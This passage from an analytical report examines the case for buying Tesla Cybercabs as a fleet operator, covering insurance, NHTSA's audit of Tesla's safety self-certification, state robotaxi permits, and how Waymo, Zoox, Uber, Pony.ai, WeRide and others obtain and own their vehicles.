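Insurers are still working out what to offer. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that standard car and liability policies do not usually cover the risks of self-driving cars, though insurers have begun to price robotaxis by the mile. Commercial vehicle insurers have traditionally based prices on how people drive, as Insurance Thought Leadership's *What Happens to Auto Insurance When There Are No Drivers?* explains. Scott (2026), in *Roamly Targets Tesla (NASDAQ*, reports that the insurance seller Roamly is aiming a policy at Cybercab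 owners. A policy for one person's car would not necessarily suit a fleet. Insurance Business, in *Tesla Cybercab production begins as shake-up for rideshare insurance looms*, expects more demand for fleet, product and cyber liability cover.

A bad software update or a hacker could cause the same mistake in every car in a fleet of 500 Cybercabs on the same day. Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, so an insurer can predict roughly how many crashes 500 of them will have. An insurer would probably charge extra for the risk of many Cybercabs failing at once, or limit what it would pay.

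Tesla may not need to buy the same insurance for its own cars. Texas lets companies that run self-driving vehicles insure themselves, according to the state motor vehicle department's page *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Tesla could pay for many crashes from its large cash reserves, but a company with 500 cars probably could not, so it would have to buy insurance.

This makes a promise from Tesla to cover claims caused by its own software one of the most valuable terms a buyer could negotiate. At 20 to 35 cents a mile, insuring 500 cars that each drive 150 miles a day would cost between $5.5 million and $9.6 million a year. If the promise cut the premium by 10 cents a mile, the operator would save about $2.7 million a year, most of what the whole fleet would earn in the example.

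## Whether the Cybercab can lawfully be sold and put to work

Federal law determines whether the Cybercab can be sold in the United States, while each state decides whether a car may carry paying passengers without a driver. So far Tesla has relied on its own judgment that the Cybercab meets the federal rules. NHTSA, the federal safety agency, has been investigating that judgment since the day paid rides began.

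### Safety rules that assume a driver

Under the US system of self-certification, each carmaker declares that its own cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which NHTSA writes and every new car must meet. The government does not approve car designs before they go on sale. A company may not legally certify a car if reasonable care would give it reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in an important respect, according to NHTSA's order to Tesla, quoted in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026).

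Several standards require equipment that only a human driver would use. FMVSS 135, the brake standard, requires the service brakes to "be activated by means of a foot control." FMVSS 111 requires mirrors. FMVSS 108, the lighting standard, requires turn signals to switch themselves off when the steering wheel turns back. Tesla's Model Y robotaxis have this equipment, but the Cybercab has no pedals, mirrors or steering wheel.

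### Tesla's reading of the rules

Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified the first Cybercabs as meeting "all applicable" standards, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the one-page document that opened the inquiry. Tesla has not published its reasoning. It could defend the certification in two ways, and may be using both.

One defence is that the car meets the standards as written. In April, Tesla North's *Tesla Found a Way to Mass Produce Its Robotaxi* (2026) described Tesla as meeting safety, bumper and theft-prevention standards through the car's design, without a waiver. That may well be true of most standards, since a bumper works the same way with or without a human driver. But it is hard to see how the car could meet the foot-brake requirement unless Tesla certified it with a pedal and then removed the pedal.

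The other defence is that a rule about a driver's equipment does not apply to a car without a driver. Lambert expects Tesla to rely mainly on this. The argument makes sense because a brake pedal is there to let a driver stop the car, and in a Cybercab it would mostly give passengers a way to interfere. Safety depends on how quickly the car stops, and Tesla can test that without a pedal.

But the brake standard covers passenger cars, with no exception for self-driving ones. NHTSA reminded Tesla in September that a carmaker cannot certify compliance with the foot-control provision without a foot-operated brake, according to CarScoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026). When Google asked about a car without pedals in 2016, NHTSA was willing to treat software as the driver under some rules, but said Google would need a rule change or an exemption for the foot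 control.

NHTSA has since proposed removing the requirement for driverless cars and has exempted Amazon's Zoox from parts of the brake standard. It would have had little reason to do either if the requirement did not apply to driverless cars.

Tesla has a better case on some other rules. For example, a requirement about what happens when a steering wheel turns could reasonably apply only to cars with steering wheels. But Tesla certified the whole car, so it has to be right about every standard, and its case looks weakest on the brake pedal.

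Tesla does not have to prove that its software drives well to certify the Cybercab, but the missing pedal remains a problem. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) reports that when NHTSA ruled on Zoox, it acknowledged that it has no performance requirements for driving software. Rob Grant, a former executive at Cruise, Aurora and Lyft, told Axios that this would make self-certification easier for Tesla, whose camera-only system has drawn heavy scrutiny.

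### What NHTSA asked and how Tesla answered

NHTSA opened its inquiry, Audit Query AQ26002, on September 3, 2026, to examine the process and technical data behind Tesla's certificate, including how far Tesla had treated some standards as inapplicable. The agency estimated that the inquiry covered 1,000 cars, but this figure does not limit how many Tesla may build.

On September 10 NHTSA followed up with a special order, a legal demand that Tesla answer 21 requests under oath. Lambert puts the maximum penalty for failing to answer fully and truthfully at $139 million. NHTSA asked which standards Tesla had decided did not apply, and how the car could be legal without an exemption. It also told Tesla to hand over any evidence that the car did not comply, including tests Tesla considered invalid.

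In several requests, NHTSA asked whether a person can drive a Cybercab with temporary controls attached, and whether Tesla relied on such controls to certify the car. Federal law forbids carmakers from disabling required safety equipment, so if Tesla certified the car with a pedal, it would have to explain why it could remove the pedal before carrying passengers. CarScoops notes that the order does not establish that Tesla certified the car this way.

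The answers were due on September 30. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until October 30. Tesla replied, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version contains a single sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." The inquiry was still open when Rivers reported this on November 6, and a week later Tesla began inviting individuals to buy the car.

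A fleet operator could ask Tesla for permission to have its lawyers read the reply in confidence. It could also ask Tesla to promise in the contract that the cars meet every federal standard, and to cover the operator's losses if they do not. Tesla might have good reasons to refuse the first request. Refusing to promise compliance would be more worrying, because Tesla has already certified compliance to the government.

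Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) describes Tesla as betting that its reading of the rules will hold up or that the rules will change before the disagreement matters. Moravy said on the July earnings call that Tesla had been "open and honest" with NHTSA about the Cybercab for years. "I don't want to say we're in lockstep," he added, "but I feel like we have a partner there." When it announced the inquiry, NHTSA said it supported automated vehicles but would enforce the existing standards until it finished rewriting them.

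### The exemption that Zoox obtained

Tesla could instead ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption, which would let it sell cars that do not meet every standard, up to a legal limit of 2,500 a year. One way to qualify is to show that the car is at least as safe overall as one that complies.

Zoox first tried the approach Tesla is taking now, self-certifying its robotaxi in 2022. Like the Cybercab, that vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an inquiry, and after about two years without a resolution, Zoox sought an exemption instead. In 2025 the agency granted one for demonstration rides and closed the inquiry. Zoox had to remove or cover any claim that its robotaxis met all the federal standards, according to Just Auto.

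Zoox needed another exemption to charge fares. NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the application in March and granted the exemption on July 31, for two years. It covers parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, mirrors, lights, windshield wipers and crash protection. Zoox may deploy 2,500 vehicles a year, or 5,000 in all, compared with the 105 in its demonstration fleet. NHTSA must also approve how Zoox uses them, through "Operational Authorizations" that the agency can expand as the software matures.

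The same deal would suit Tesla badly, because 2,500 Cybercabs is about a week's output at the Texas factory's installed capacity. Even at November's slower pace of about 20 registrations a day, Tesla would use up a year's allowance in roughly four months. A fleet operator that wanted 500 cars would take a fifth of that allowance.

Tesla would probably keep nearly all of those 2,500 cars for its own service, so its plan to sell Cybercabs depends on self-certification even more than the Tesla Robotaxi service does. NHTSA's control over where exempt cars run would also complicate sales, because Tesla would have to impose each new restriction on owners who had already paid.

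### Rules that may change too late for the first cars

NHTSA has begun work on eight rule changes for automated vehicles, including changes to the rules on brake pedals, windshield wipers, lighting and mirrors. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for cars that only software can drive, according to The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles*. These cars would still have to stop within the same distance, but EVwire notes that carmakers could use a different test to show that they do.

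In September The Next Web expected NHTSA to adopt the brake rule later in the year. That would remove the biggest obstacle to selling the Cybercab but leave the other standards unsettled. NHTSA was taking comments on its lighting proposal until November 25, according to PRIA's *NHTSA Denies Petition for Tesla Pedal Mix-Up Vehicle Recall*, so it is unlikely to finish the lighting rule before 2027.

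New rules might not help the first buyers either, because NHTSA normally judges a car by the standards in force when it was built. A Cybercab built in 2026 could therefore remain noncompliant after the pedal requirement ended, even if an identical car built a year later complied.

NHTSA has also proposed giving itself the power to extend exemptions to cars built before an exemption takes effect. The Department of Transportation accepted comments until September 30. If the proposal is adopted, NHTSA could exempt Cybercabs that are already on the road, within the yearly limit. A fleet operator that can wait would still be safer buying cars built after the new standards take effect.

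### What changes when Tesla sells a car

The federal standards apply to Tesla even if it keeps its Cybercabs. In a letter to Zoox, NHTSA explained that the law generally forbids manufacturing, selling, offering for sale or introducing into interstate commerce a vehicle that does not comply. If the Cybercab fails a standard, Tesla has probably already broken the law by building it and putting it into service.

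A fleet operator would be in a better legal position than Tesla. The prohibition on selling noncompliant vehicles no longer applies once someone has bought the car in good faith for a purpose other than resale. An operator that bought Cybercabs to carry passengers could therefore run them, and later sell them, without breaking that prohibition itself. Its risk would be the financial one of owning cars that Tesla might have to recall.

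The law allows a fine of about $27,900 for each noncompliant car, up to roughly $139 million for a related series of violations. Tesla would reach that ceiling at about 5,000 cars, so selling another 50,000 would not increase the fine. But recall costs would rise with every car, and Tesla would owe each outside owner a remedy.

### What a recall would do to a fleet

A recall could be minor. In September someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate whether Tesla's robotaxis, including Cybercabs, exceed speed limits in active school zones. The agency opened a review on October 9, and its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports and no crashes. If NHTSA found a defect, Tesla could probably correct it in every car with a software update, and a fleet operator might lose no more than a few hours of service.

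A finding that the car needs a brake pedal and mirrors would be far more serious. Tesla would have to offer owners a free repair, a replacement, or a refund of the purchase price less depreciation. Tesla has built a Cybercab with a steering wheel, so a conversion might be possible, but an operator would not want a taxi that gives passengers working controls. If Tesla attempted a repair and did not finish it within 60 days of the owner bringing the car in, the law would presume that it had taken too long, and Tesla would have to replace the car or refund the money.

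The company in the earlier example bought 500 Cybercabs for $15 million, using $12 million in borrowed money. If Tesla refunded the cars after one year, based on a five-year life, the company would receive about $12 million. After repaying the roughly $9.9 million it still owed the bank, it would have about $2.1 million left of the $3 million it had put in. Tesla could argue for a smaller refund because a car that carries passengers all day wears out faster than a private one. The refund would not cover the depot lease or the fares the company had expected to earn.

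Waiting for a remedy could cost the company more. In three months off the road, it would lose about $6.8 million in fares, at $150 a day per car, and still owe about $1.1 million in loan payments and subscriptions.

| Event | Could Tesla deliver more cars? | Could the operator keep its cars running? |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla stops sales while it checks a problem | No | Yes, unless Tesla or a state stops them |
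| Recall that a software update can fix | Not until it has installed the update | Usually, though Tesla might suspend driving first |
| NHTSA finds that the car fails the brake standard | No, without a new design, rule or exemption | Perhaps, but Tesla or a state might stop them |
| NHTSA grants an exemption | Up to 2,500 a year | Yes, if the exemption covers cars already built |

Owners can generally keep using a recalled car legally, so whether a recalled Cybercab fleet could run would depend mostly on Tesla, which can switch off the driving software. But a rental company with 35 or more rental cars may not rent out a recalled one until it is repaired. This rule covers cars "rented without a driver," a phrase Congress wrote for ordinary rental cars, and it is unclear whether a Cybercab ride would count as a rental.

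Tesla could also ask NHTSA to excuse a violation as inconsequential to safety. If NHTSA agreed, Tesla would avoid the recall but might still be barred from selling its unsold cars. In November 2025, after Ford had sought such a decision, NHTSA noted that no ruling would lift the ban on dealers and distributors selling affected vehicles they still held.

Still, NHTSA seems more likely to change its rules or negotiate an exemption than to force Cybercabs off the road. It wants driverless cars to succeed, and it gave Zoox a way to keep operating after a similar dispute. The more likely harm to a fleet operator is a long delay in deliveries while it pays for an empty depot.

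### Permission from the states

A Cybercab that meets every federal standard still needs a state's permission to carry paying passengers. States differ on who must get that permission, and it is not always the car's owner.

Since May 2026, Texas has required companies that run driverless cars commercially to have an authorization from its motor vehicle department. Tesla has one for its own fleet and maintains the list of cars it covers. Tesla could probably add an outside owner's cars to that list if it remained responsible for running them. An operator that wanted to run its own service would probably need its own authorization and Tesla's help to show that the software met the state's requirements.

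Texas separately licenses ride-hailing companies, and Tesla's subsidiary Tesla Robotaxi, LLC obtained a license in August 2025. A buyer that offers rides through its own app might need one too. Under a 2017 state law, the owner of the automated driving system counts as the operator when the state enforces traffic rules. Tesla is the operator while it owns the whole car. After a sale, the buyer owns the cameras and the computer while Tesla still controls the software, which could make it unclear who owns the system. The contract should therefore specify who pays traffic fines.

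Florida does not require a special state permit for driverless cars. Under a 2019 law, the driving system counts as the operator while it is switched on. A driverless car working for a ride-hailing network needs at least $1 million in liability insurance, and cities generally may not add their own rules. Legally, Florida is the easiest of the three states for an outside owner, but the owner would still need Tesla to supply the software and authorize commercial use.

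Nevada gives the central role to the ride-hailing company. The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2026) lists Tesla Robotaxi, LLC as the applicant for an "Autonomous Vehicle Network Company" permit. In late July, the state initially allowed Tesla only 10 cars, confined them to the Las Vegas Strip and capped their speed at 45 miles an hour, according to The Next Web's *Tesla asked Las Vegas for 5,000 robotaxis and Nevada granted 10*. Fortune (2026) reported that the state also required supervision.

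On August 20, 2026, Nevada approved up to 5,000 fully autonomous Tesla cars in Clark County for the first 12 months after it issues the permit. The Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) required Tesla to meet conditions before carrying passengers, including vehicle inspections, insurance and filing its fares. Tesla also needs the authority's approval to change the service area. The state's motor vehicle department separately issued Tesla a certificate for testing on public roads in September 2025, according to Particle.news' *Tesla Wins Nevada Permit to Test Robotaxi on Public Roads*. Tesla also had to certify its cars for regular operation before offering paid rides.

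| State | Who needs permission | Where an outside owner would probably stand |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | The company that runs the driverless cars commercially | Under Tesla's authorization, or with its own |
| Florida | Nobody needs a special driverless permit | Responsible for registration and insurance, but dependent on Tesla's software |
| Nevada | The company that runs the ride-hailing network | Under Tesla's permit, or with its own permit for a separate app |

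Nevada approved a "fleet" of up to 5,000 cars but did not specify in its announcement whether that includes cars Tesla does not own. If it does, outside owners' cars would use up part of Tesla's allowance. That should not matter in the first year, since Tesla would be happy to reach about 2,500 cars. EVwire reports that Tesla will use Model Ys first, so operators are unlikely to start with Cybercabs.

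Nevada also approved up to 1,000 cars each for Waymo and Aviari Services, LLC. OECD's *Nevada Approves Large-Scale Robotaxi Deployment by Tesla, Uber, and Waymo* (2026), an AI-generated summary, names Uber instead of Aviari. If Aviari is working with Uber, Nevada may be willing to license a network that uses another company's driving software. That would help a fleet operator that wanted its own app.

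The area that Nevada approved includes Harry Reid International Airport, but any robotaxi company also needs authorization from the Clark County Department of Aviation before it may serve the airport.

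## How Waymo and other robotaxi operators get their vehicles

A robotaxi business has six roles: building the car, supplying the driving system (sensors, computers and software), owning the car, running the depot, selling rides, and paying for crashes when the business is liable. Tesla fills all six for its own Cybercabs. Under the platform model, buyers would own the cars, probably run the depots, and perhaps take on some of the liability.

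Waymo buys its cars from automakers and retains ownership of them. Pony.ai, a Chinese developer of driving systems, comes closest to Tesla's plan because it sells robotaxis to outside owners and keeps charging them for the software.

### Where Waymo's cars come from

Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. According to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026), it relied for years mostly on the Jaguar I-Pace, an electric SUV that went out of production in December 2024. Waymo took its last delivery early in 2025 and planned to turn more than 2,000 further I-Paces into robotaxis by the end of 2026. Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through US manufacturing* (2025) describes the plant in Mesa, Arizona, where Waymo and the contract manufacturer Magna install the driving systems. Waymo expects the plant to produce tens of thousands of robotaxis a year at full capacity.

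Waymo's successor to the I-Pace is the Ojai, an electric van from Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely. Zeekr builds the vans in Ningbo and ships them to Mesa, where Waymo adds its own hardware, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break*.

By August 2026 Waymo had imported more than 3,200 Zeekr vans, over 2,600 of them that year, Electrek reports. But only about 300 of these vans, called Ojais, were in its commercial fleet that month, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026). So fewer than one in ten of the imported vans were in service. Many were probably waiting for their driving systems or for testing. Waymo may also have been stocking up before a US rule restricting Chinese connectivity and driving software in cars takes effect for 2027. The vans have to satisfy that rule even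 though Waymo installs its own driving software.

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October and wanted 8,000 by the end of the year, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026). That meant adding about 55 cars a day, nearly three times the rate at which Tesla was registering Cybercabs in Texas in November. Herger reports that Waymo expected to have imported 5,100 Zeekr vans by then, so equipping the vans and putting them into service looked harder than buying them.

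Waymo's main risk is that it doesn't control production of its cars. Jaguar stopped making one model Waymo uses, and American trade policy could cut off its supply of the next. Waymo can protect itself by switching carmakers, which would be harder for a company with its own car factory. It also plans to use the Hyundai Ioniq 5, though Herger notes that people have spotted very few so far.

Toyota will take over part of the work Waymo now does in Mesa. In November 2026, Toyota presented a robotaxi version of its bZ electric crossover, with automatic doors and Waymo's sensors on the roof, bumpers and fenders. *Waymo's Next Driverless Taxi Is A Factory-Built Toyota bZ* (Pappas, 2026) reports that Toyota will assemble the car and install Waymo's hardware in a single plant, Takaoka in Japan. The cars will enter service in Japan in 2027, and Waymo will then use them in the UK and other markets.

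Fitting the hardware at the factory saves a second round of assembly, and using a Japanese car avoids the American restrictions on Chinese ones. But Waymo will depend on Toyota for more of the finished robotaxi. The two companies are also studying how to put Waymo's driving system into privately owned Toyotas. Waymo would then have private owners relying on its software, as Tesla will, but Toyota would sell them the cars.

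### What one of Waymo's cars costs

Outside estimates put the total cost of an Ojai at roughly $100,000 to $125,000, compared with about $200,000 for an I-Pace robotaxi. The estimates differ in how they break down the Ojai's cost. Sherwood News' *What Google's new Waymo van means for Tesla* uses figures from the bank Morgan Stanley, while Carscoops and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Imports 3,200 Zeekr Robotaxis Despite Super High Tariffs* (2026) start with the van's import value and add a tariff.

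| Source | Van | Tariff | Driving system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherwood News | $38,000 | Not listed | $85,000 | About $125,000 |
| Carscoops | $38,000 | $48,500, at 127.5% | $25,000 | About $111,500 |
| CleanTechnica | $38,000 to $38,500 | About $39,000, at 102.5% | $25,000, before installation | About $103,000 |

The totals are close partly by coincidence, because Morgan Stanley's does not include a tariff, while the other two do but assume a much cheaper driving system. If Morgan Stanley were right about the driving system and Carscoops about the tariff, an Ojai would cost more than $170,000. But The Next Web puts the hardware below $20,000 and argues that the tariff applies to a lower value because Waymo imports stripped-down vehicles.

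Herger's range of $98,000 to $115,000, including the tariff, is consistent with the cheaper hardware. $110,000 is a reasonable figure for comparison with Tesla, about four and a half times the $24,600 that a Cybercab might cost to build. Part of the difference comes from the larger vehicle and the radar and lidar, which Tesla doesn't use.

### Who owns Waymo's fleet and who looks after it

Waymo pays for its cars itself, partly with borrowed money. DiMauro (2026) reports in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that the company will use some of a new $5 billion loan to reach 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. The lenders include PIMCO, Blackstone and Sixth Street. At $110,000 each, the 16,000 additional cars would cost about $1.8 billion, a little over a third of the loan. Tesla could build the same number of Cybercabs for about $400 million.

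The loan is evidence that a robotaxi company can grow fast while owning and operating its cars rather than selling them to outsiders, at least if it has Alphabet behind it. Lenders were willing to help pay for thousands of Waymo's cars, even though these cars are far more expensive than Cybercabs.

Waymo has been much more willing to let other companies run depots and handle bookings. In September 2024 it agreed with Uber that passengers in Austin and Atlanta would book its cars through Uber's app. Uber took on cleaning, repairs and other depot work in both cities, while Waymo remained responsible for the driving system and roadside assistance.

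In December 2024, Waymo chose Moove to run its depots and charging in Phoenix and later in Miami, where passengers use Waymo's own app. Moove began by financing cars for ride-hailing drivers in Nigeria. In July 2025, Waymo picked the rental company Avis Budget to manage its fleet in Dallas.

In all three deals, as Waymo announced them, the partners agreed to look after Waymo's cars and did not have to buy any. Waymo gets local staff and sites and keeps control of the fleet, but unless the partners' fees vary with fares, it has to pay them even when the cars aren't busy. In Austin and Atlanta, Waymo also reaches existing Uber customers, but Uber learns about those customers and could later send them to another company's robotaxis.

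The deals also show that Tesla could get parking, mechanics and experience with large fleets from a rental company without selling it any cars.

### Zoox does everything itself

Amazon's Zoox builds its own vehicle, supplies the driving system and runs the service. It opened a factory in Hayward, California, in June 2025 and said the plant could eventually assemble more than 10,000 robotaxis a year. A year later it introduced a new version meant for large-scale production, according to Moon's *Amazon Zoox's latest robotaxi looks (marginally) less like a toy car* (2026). Carscoops' *Zoox Unveils Its Production-Intent Robotaxi, Arrives Later This Year* (2026) reported that the new version would arrive later that year.

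Zoox's arrangement most resembles Tesla's present one. Zoox can design the cabin entirely for passengers and doesn't have to agree with a carmaker on every change. But it bears the cost of a factory as well as a fleet, and if the vehicle has a serious fault, it has no other model to put on the road, while Tesla can fall back on the Model Y.

Zoox's federal exemption allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year, a quarter of what its Hayward plant could build. This cap limits how far Zoox can spread the cost of the factory, and it would give the company little reason to sell vehicles to outside owners.

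### Uber and the cars it plans to own

Uber has mostly avoided owning cars because its drivers bring their own, but robotaxis have changed that. Under an agreement announced in July 2025, Uber and its fleet partners were to deploy at least 20,000 Lucid Gravity SUVs over six years. Lucid builds the car, Nuro supplies the driving system, and Uber sells the rides. Uber or a fleet partner owns and maintains each car.

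The agreement is still far from producing a large fleet. The companies began driverless tests in the San Francisco Bay Area on November 24, 2026 (Moon, *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*, 2026). Employees will ride first, and the companies expect to open the service to the public in the first quarter of 2027 (GeekRadar, *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty*, 2026). Uber had originally aimed for 2026.

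Owning the cars helps Uber avoid depending on robotaxi companies that have their own apps. Waymo could decide to offer rides only through its own app in its best cities, but it doesn't control the Lucids that Uber owns. But Uber also takes on much of the risk that a Cybercab buyer would face, because the cars lose value even if Nuro's software isn't ready.

Uber is still in a safer position than a Cybercab buyer would be. It controls the app, so nobody else sets its fares or takes a platform fee. The Gravity also has a steering wheel. If Uber were disappointed with Nuro's software, it could hire people to drive the cars, sell them as ordinary SUVs, or ask another developer to refit them. None of these options would be cheap, but a Cybercab owner would need Tesla's help for any of them.

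### Volkswagen and Mobileye

Volkswagen sells vehicles to robotaxi companies and runs its own service. Its subsidiary Moia uses the ID. Buzz, an electric van, with a driving system from the Israeli company Mobileye. According to *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg* (Popa, 2026), Moia was offering free rides in Hamburg in July 2026 with safety operators aboard. Moia planned to start in the United States later that year through Uber and Beep, an operator of self-driving shuttles.

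Another customer, the American developer May Mobility, will use the same van with a different driving system. It announced in November 2026 that it would put 10,000 driverless ID. Buzz vans on the road over five years. Uber, Lyft and other ride-hailing companies may get the first of them in 2028, according to Stumpf in *The VW ID. Buzz Is Getting A New Job As A Robotaxi*. Volkswagen gains even if Moia fails, since it can sell vans to whichever developer does best.

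Supplying vans this way leaves Volkswagen dependent on other companies' software, and it has had trouble settling on a supplier. *Wayve In, Mobileye Out?* (Herger, 2026) asks whether Volkswagen is replacing Mobileye with Wayve, a British developer. Herger notes that Volkswagen and Ford spent billions on an earlier developer, Argo AI, before abandoning it. An operator that buys a Volkswagen robotaxi would want to know who will maintain the driving system five years later.

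Mobileye has made its money by selling driving technology to carmakers, but InsideEVs' *Mobileye, Supplier Of Robotaxi Tech, Is Launching Its Own Robotaxi Fleet* reports that it now wants its own fleet. The service will start in one American city in 2027, according to Elektroniknet's *Mobileye launches its own autonomous ride-hailing service*. Tesla is moving in the opposite direction, with its plan to sell Cybercabs to fleet operators.

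This somewhat supports Lambert's suspicion that operating robotaxis is the most profitable part of the business. But operating in a single city is also a sensible way to show customers that the technology works, and Mobileye may need that demonstration more if Volkswagen is considering other suppliers. Operating a fleet will put Mobileye in competition with the companies it supplies. Tesla would have the same problem if it sold Cybercabs to operators in cities where it runs its own.

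### Pony.ai, the nearest precedent

Pony.ai develops driving systems and runs robotaxis in several Chinese cities. Its current cars are versions of models from Toyota and the Chinese carmakers BAIC and GAC. Abroad, and partly in China, it uses what it calls a joint-fleet model, in which other companies pay for the cars.

每经网's *小马智行三季度Robotaxi收入占比首度逼近四成，经营杠杆效应逐步显现* (2026), an article from a Chinese business newspaper, quotes Pony.ai's finance chief on how the company works with its partners. Pony.ai supplies a car with its driving system installed and receives a share of the income or a licence fee. A ride-hailing company brings the passengers, and a local firm manages and maintains the fleet. 杨 (2026), in *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿元，同比增长75.2%*, describes partners buying the robotaxis and paying the licence fee for as long as the cars are in use.

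A Pony.ai partner pays once for the car but keeps paying for the software, and the car can work as a robotaxi only while Pony.ai supports it. This is very close to Tesla's platform model. The main difference is who runs the booking app. In Zagreb, Croatia, passengers book Pony.ai's cars through Uber or the local company Verne, so Pony.ai doesn't control the fares as Tesla would. Pony.ai's cars also have steering wheels, so an owner could use them with drivers if the licence ended.

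Pony.ai's robotaxi revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 119 million yuan (about $18 million), 165% more than a year earlier, and deliveries to joint fleets contributed to the increase. The company had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year.

Product sales supplied about 55% of Pony.ai's revenue growth in the first nine months of 2026, based on figures in 虎嗅网's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026). It reports that product revenue rose 124.5%, mainly because the company delivered robotaxis to joint fleets, while service revenue rose 66%. Products' share of revenue rose from 39.3% to 46.6%.

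Pony.ai earns money when it delivers a car, whatever happens to the car afterwards, so the article argues that the real test is whether partners order again and keep paying for licences. For Tesla, too, repeat orders from fleet operators in 2029 would be much stronger evidence for the plan than the sale of a few thousand Cybercabs to the same operators in 2027.

Pony AI's *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) describes more than 4,000 cars for Uber and other partners as a pipeline still under negotiation. News reports by 每经网 and 杨 overstate the orders by saying the partners have committed to these cars. The company's wording is safer to rely on, since it had every reason to announce firm orders if it had them. About half of the cars are for a plan with Uber to put more than 2,000 robotaxis in five European cities, including Zagreb, London and Manchester.

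Zagreb is the only one of these cities where Pony.ai has reported commercial rides. The service opened in April 2026, and Pony.ai began carrying invited passengers without a safety driver in September. By the end of October the cars had driven more than 200,000 kilometres over several thousand trips. The whole service averaged about 600 miles a day, which four Cybercabs could cover at the 150 miles a day assumed earlier. That is too little driving to show whether an owner can make a profit.

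Pony.ai is still losing money, with an operating loss of $68.7 million on total revenue of $44.6 million in the third quarter. According to 虎嗅网, its cars in Guangzhou and Shenzhen now individually bring in more than they cost to run, but not enough to cover research, head office and expansion into new cities. Fleet owners don't bear those costs directly, so they could make money even while Pony.ai doesn't, but their cars depend on a supplier that still needs investors' cash.

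Pony.ai's insurance premium per car fell by 19% when it renewed the policies on its current robotaxis. It now pays about 40% of what insurance costs for a taxi with a human driver, down from about half in 2025. In the earlier Cybercab example, insurance made up 20 of the 40 cents in running costs per mile. If American insurers made a similar cut as they gained experience with Tesla's cars, an owner's yearly profit would rise by about $2,100.

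### WeRide and Baidu

WeRide, another Chinese developer, relies even more on outside money abroad. It provides the driving system and remote support, while local partners pay for the cars and handle the other operations, according to WeRide's *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). In Madrid, WeRide will supply the technology, Uber will provide the passengers, and AVOMO will operate the fleet. They obtained a Spanish licence in September that so far covers deployment and testing, according to Monika's *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026* (2026).

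WeRide's fleet in the Middle East grew from about 400 robotaxis at the end of July to about 600 at the end of October. If its partners paid for the additional cars, as its business model requires, this growth is the best sign so far that outside owners will keep investing in robotaxis they cannot run without the developer. However, the partners may have agreed to buy the new cars long before they saw what the old ones earned, which would make the growth weaker evidence.

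More than 90% of WeRide's robotaxi revenue in the third quarter came from outside China, although only about a quarter of its 2,300 robotaxis were in the Middle East. Partners' payments for the cars may explain part of this gap. WeRide says its robotaxis in Guangzhou average 21 trips a day each and earn more than they cost to run. 凤凰网财经's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026) points out that the company did not disclose the profit or loss per car.

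According to the same report, WeRide's cash and short-term investments fell by about 2.5 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, to 4.7 billion yuan (about $700 million). At that rate they would last another 17 months, though WeRide's finance chief expects them to last more than four years. Some of the fall may be from spending that won't recur. Still, owners of WeRide's cars face the risk that the company will run out of money. Cybercab owners would mostly avoid that risk, because Tesla has ample cash and a large business outside robotaxis. Their greater risk is that Tesla will change its terms.

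Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had reached 30 cities by October 2026, according to 虎嗅网. In July 2025 Baidu agreed with Uber to put thousands of its cars on Uber's app outside the United States and mainland China. The agreement brings Baidu passengers in places where few people have its app, but Baidu has to share the fares. It is a less useful precedent for Tesla than Pony.ai's joint fleets, because Uber agreed to offer rides in the cars and did not have to buy them.

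### Why Waymo's choice is only a partial guide

Waymo buys the car from another company, adds its own driving system, and keeps ownership of both. Tesla builds the car and the driving system together, and would sell the car but keep control of the driving software.

The difference is clearest when the software fails. Suppose a fault stops 1,000 robotaxis for 30 days, and each would have earned $150 a day in fares. Waymo would lose all $4.5 million. If Tesla had sold the cars and charged a 30% platform fee, it would lose $1.35 million and the owners would lose $3.15 million, unless their contract provided for compensation. Waymo therefore has a stronger financial reason to prevent such a fault, but Tesla would need less capital and lose less if the business went badly.

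Waymo could hardly sell its cars at a profit, so its choice to keep them is weak evidence against Tesla's plan, even though Waymo has far more experience. In the earlier example, an owner with $54,750 a year in fares had about $16,400 left after a 30% platform fee and running costs. An Ojai at $110,000, written off over five years, would cost that owner $22,000 a year. The owner would lose about $5,600 a year even if Waymo sold the van at cost and charged nothing more for the software. Waymo pays no platform fee on its own app, so it would make about $10,900 a year from the same van.

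A Cybercab costs its owner only $6,000 a year on the same basis, and this low price makes sales to outsiders possible. Waymo's decision to keep its cars is therefore weak evidence about whether Tesla should sell some of its own. It would be much better evidence if the cost of Waymo's cars fell to $50,000 each and Waymo still sold none.

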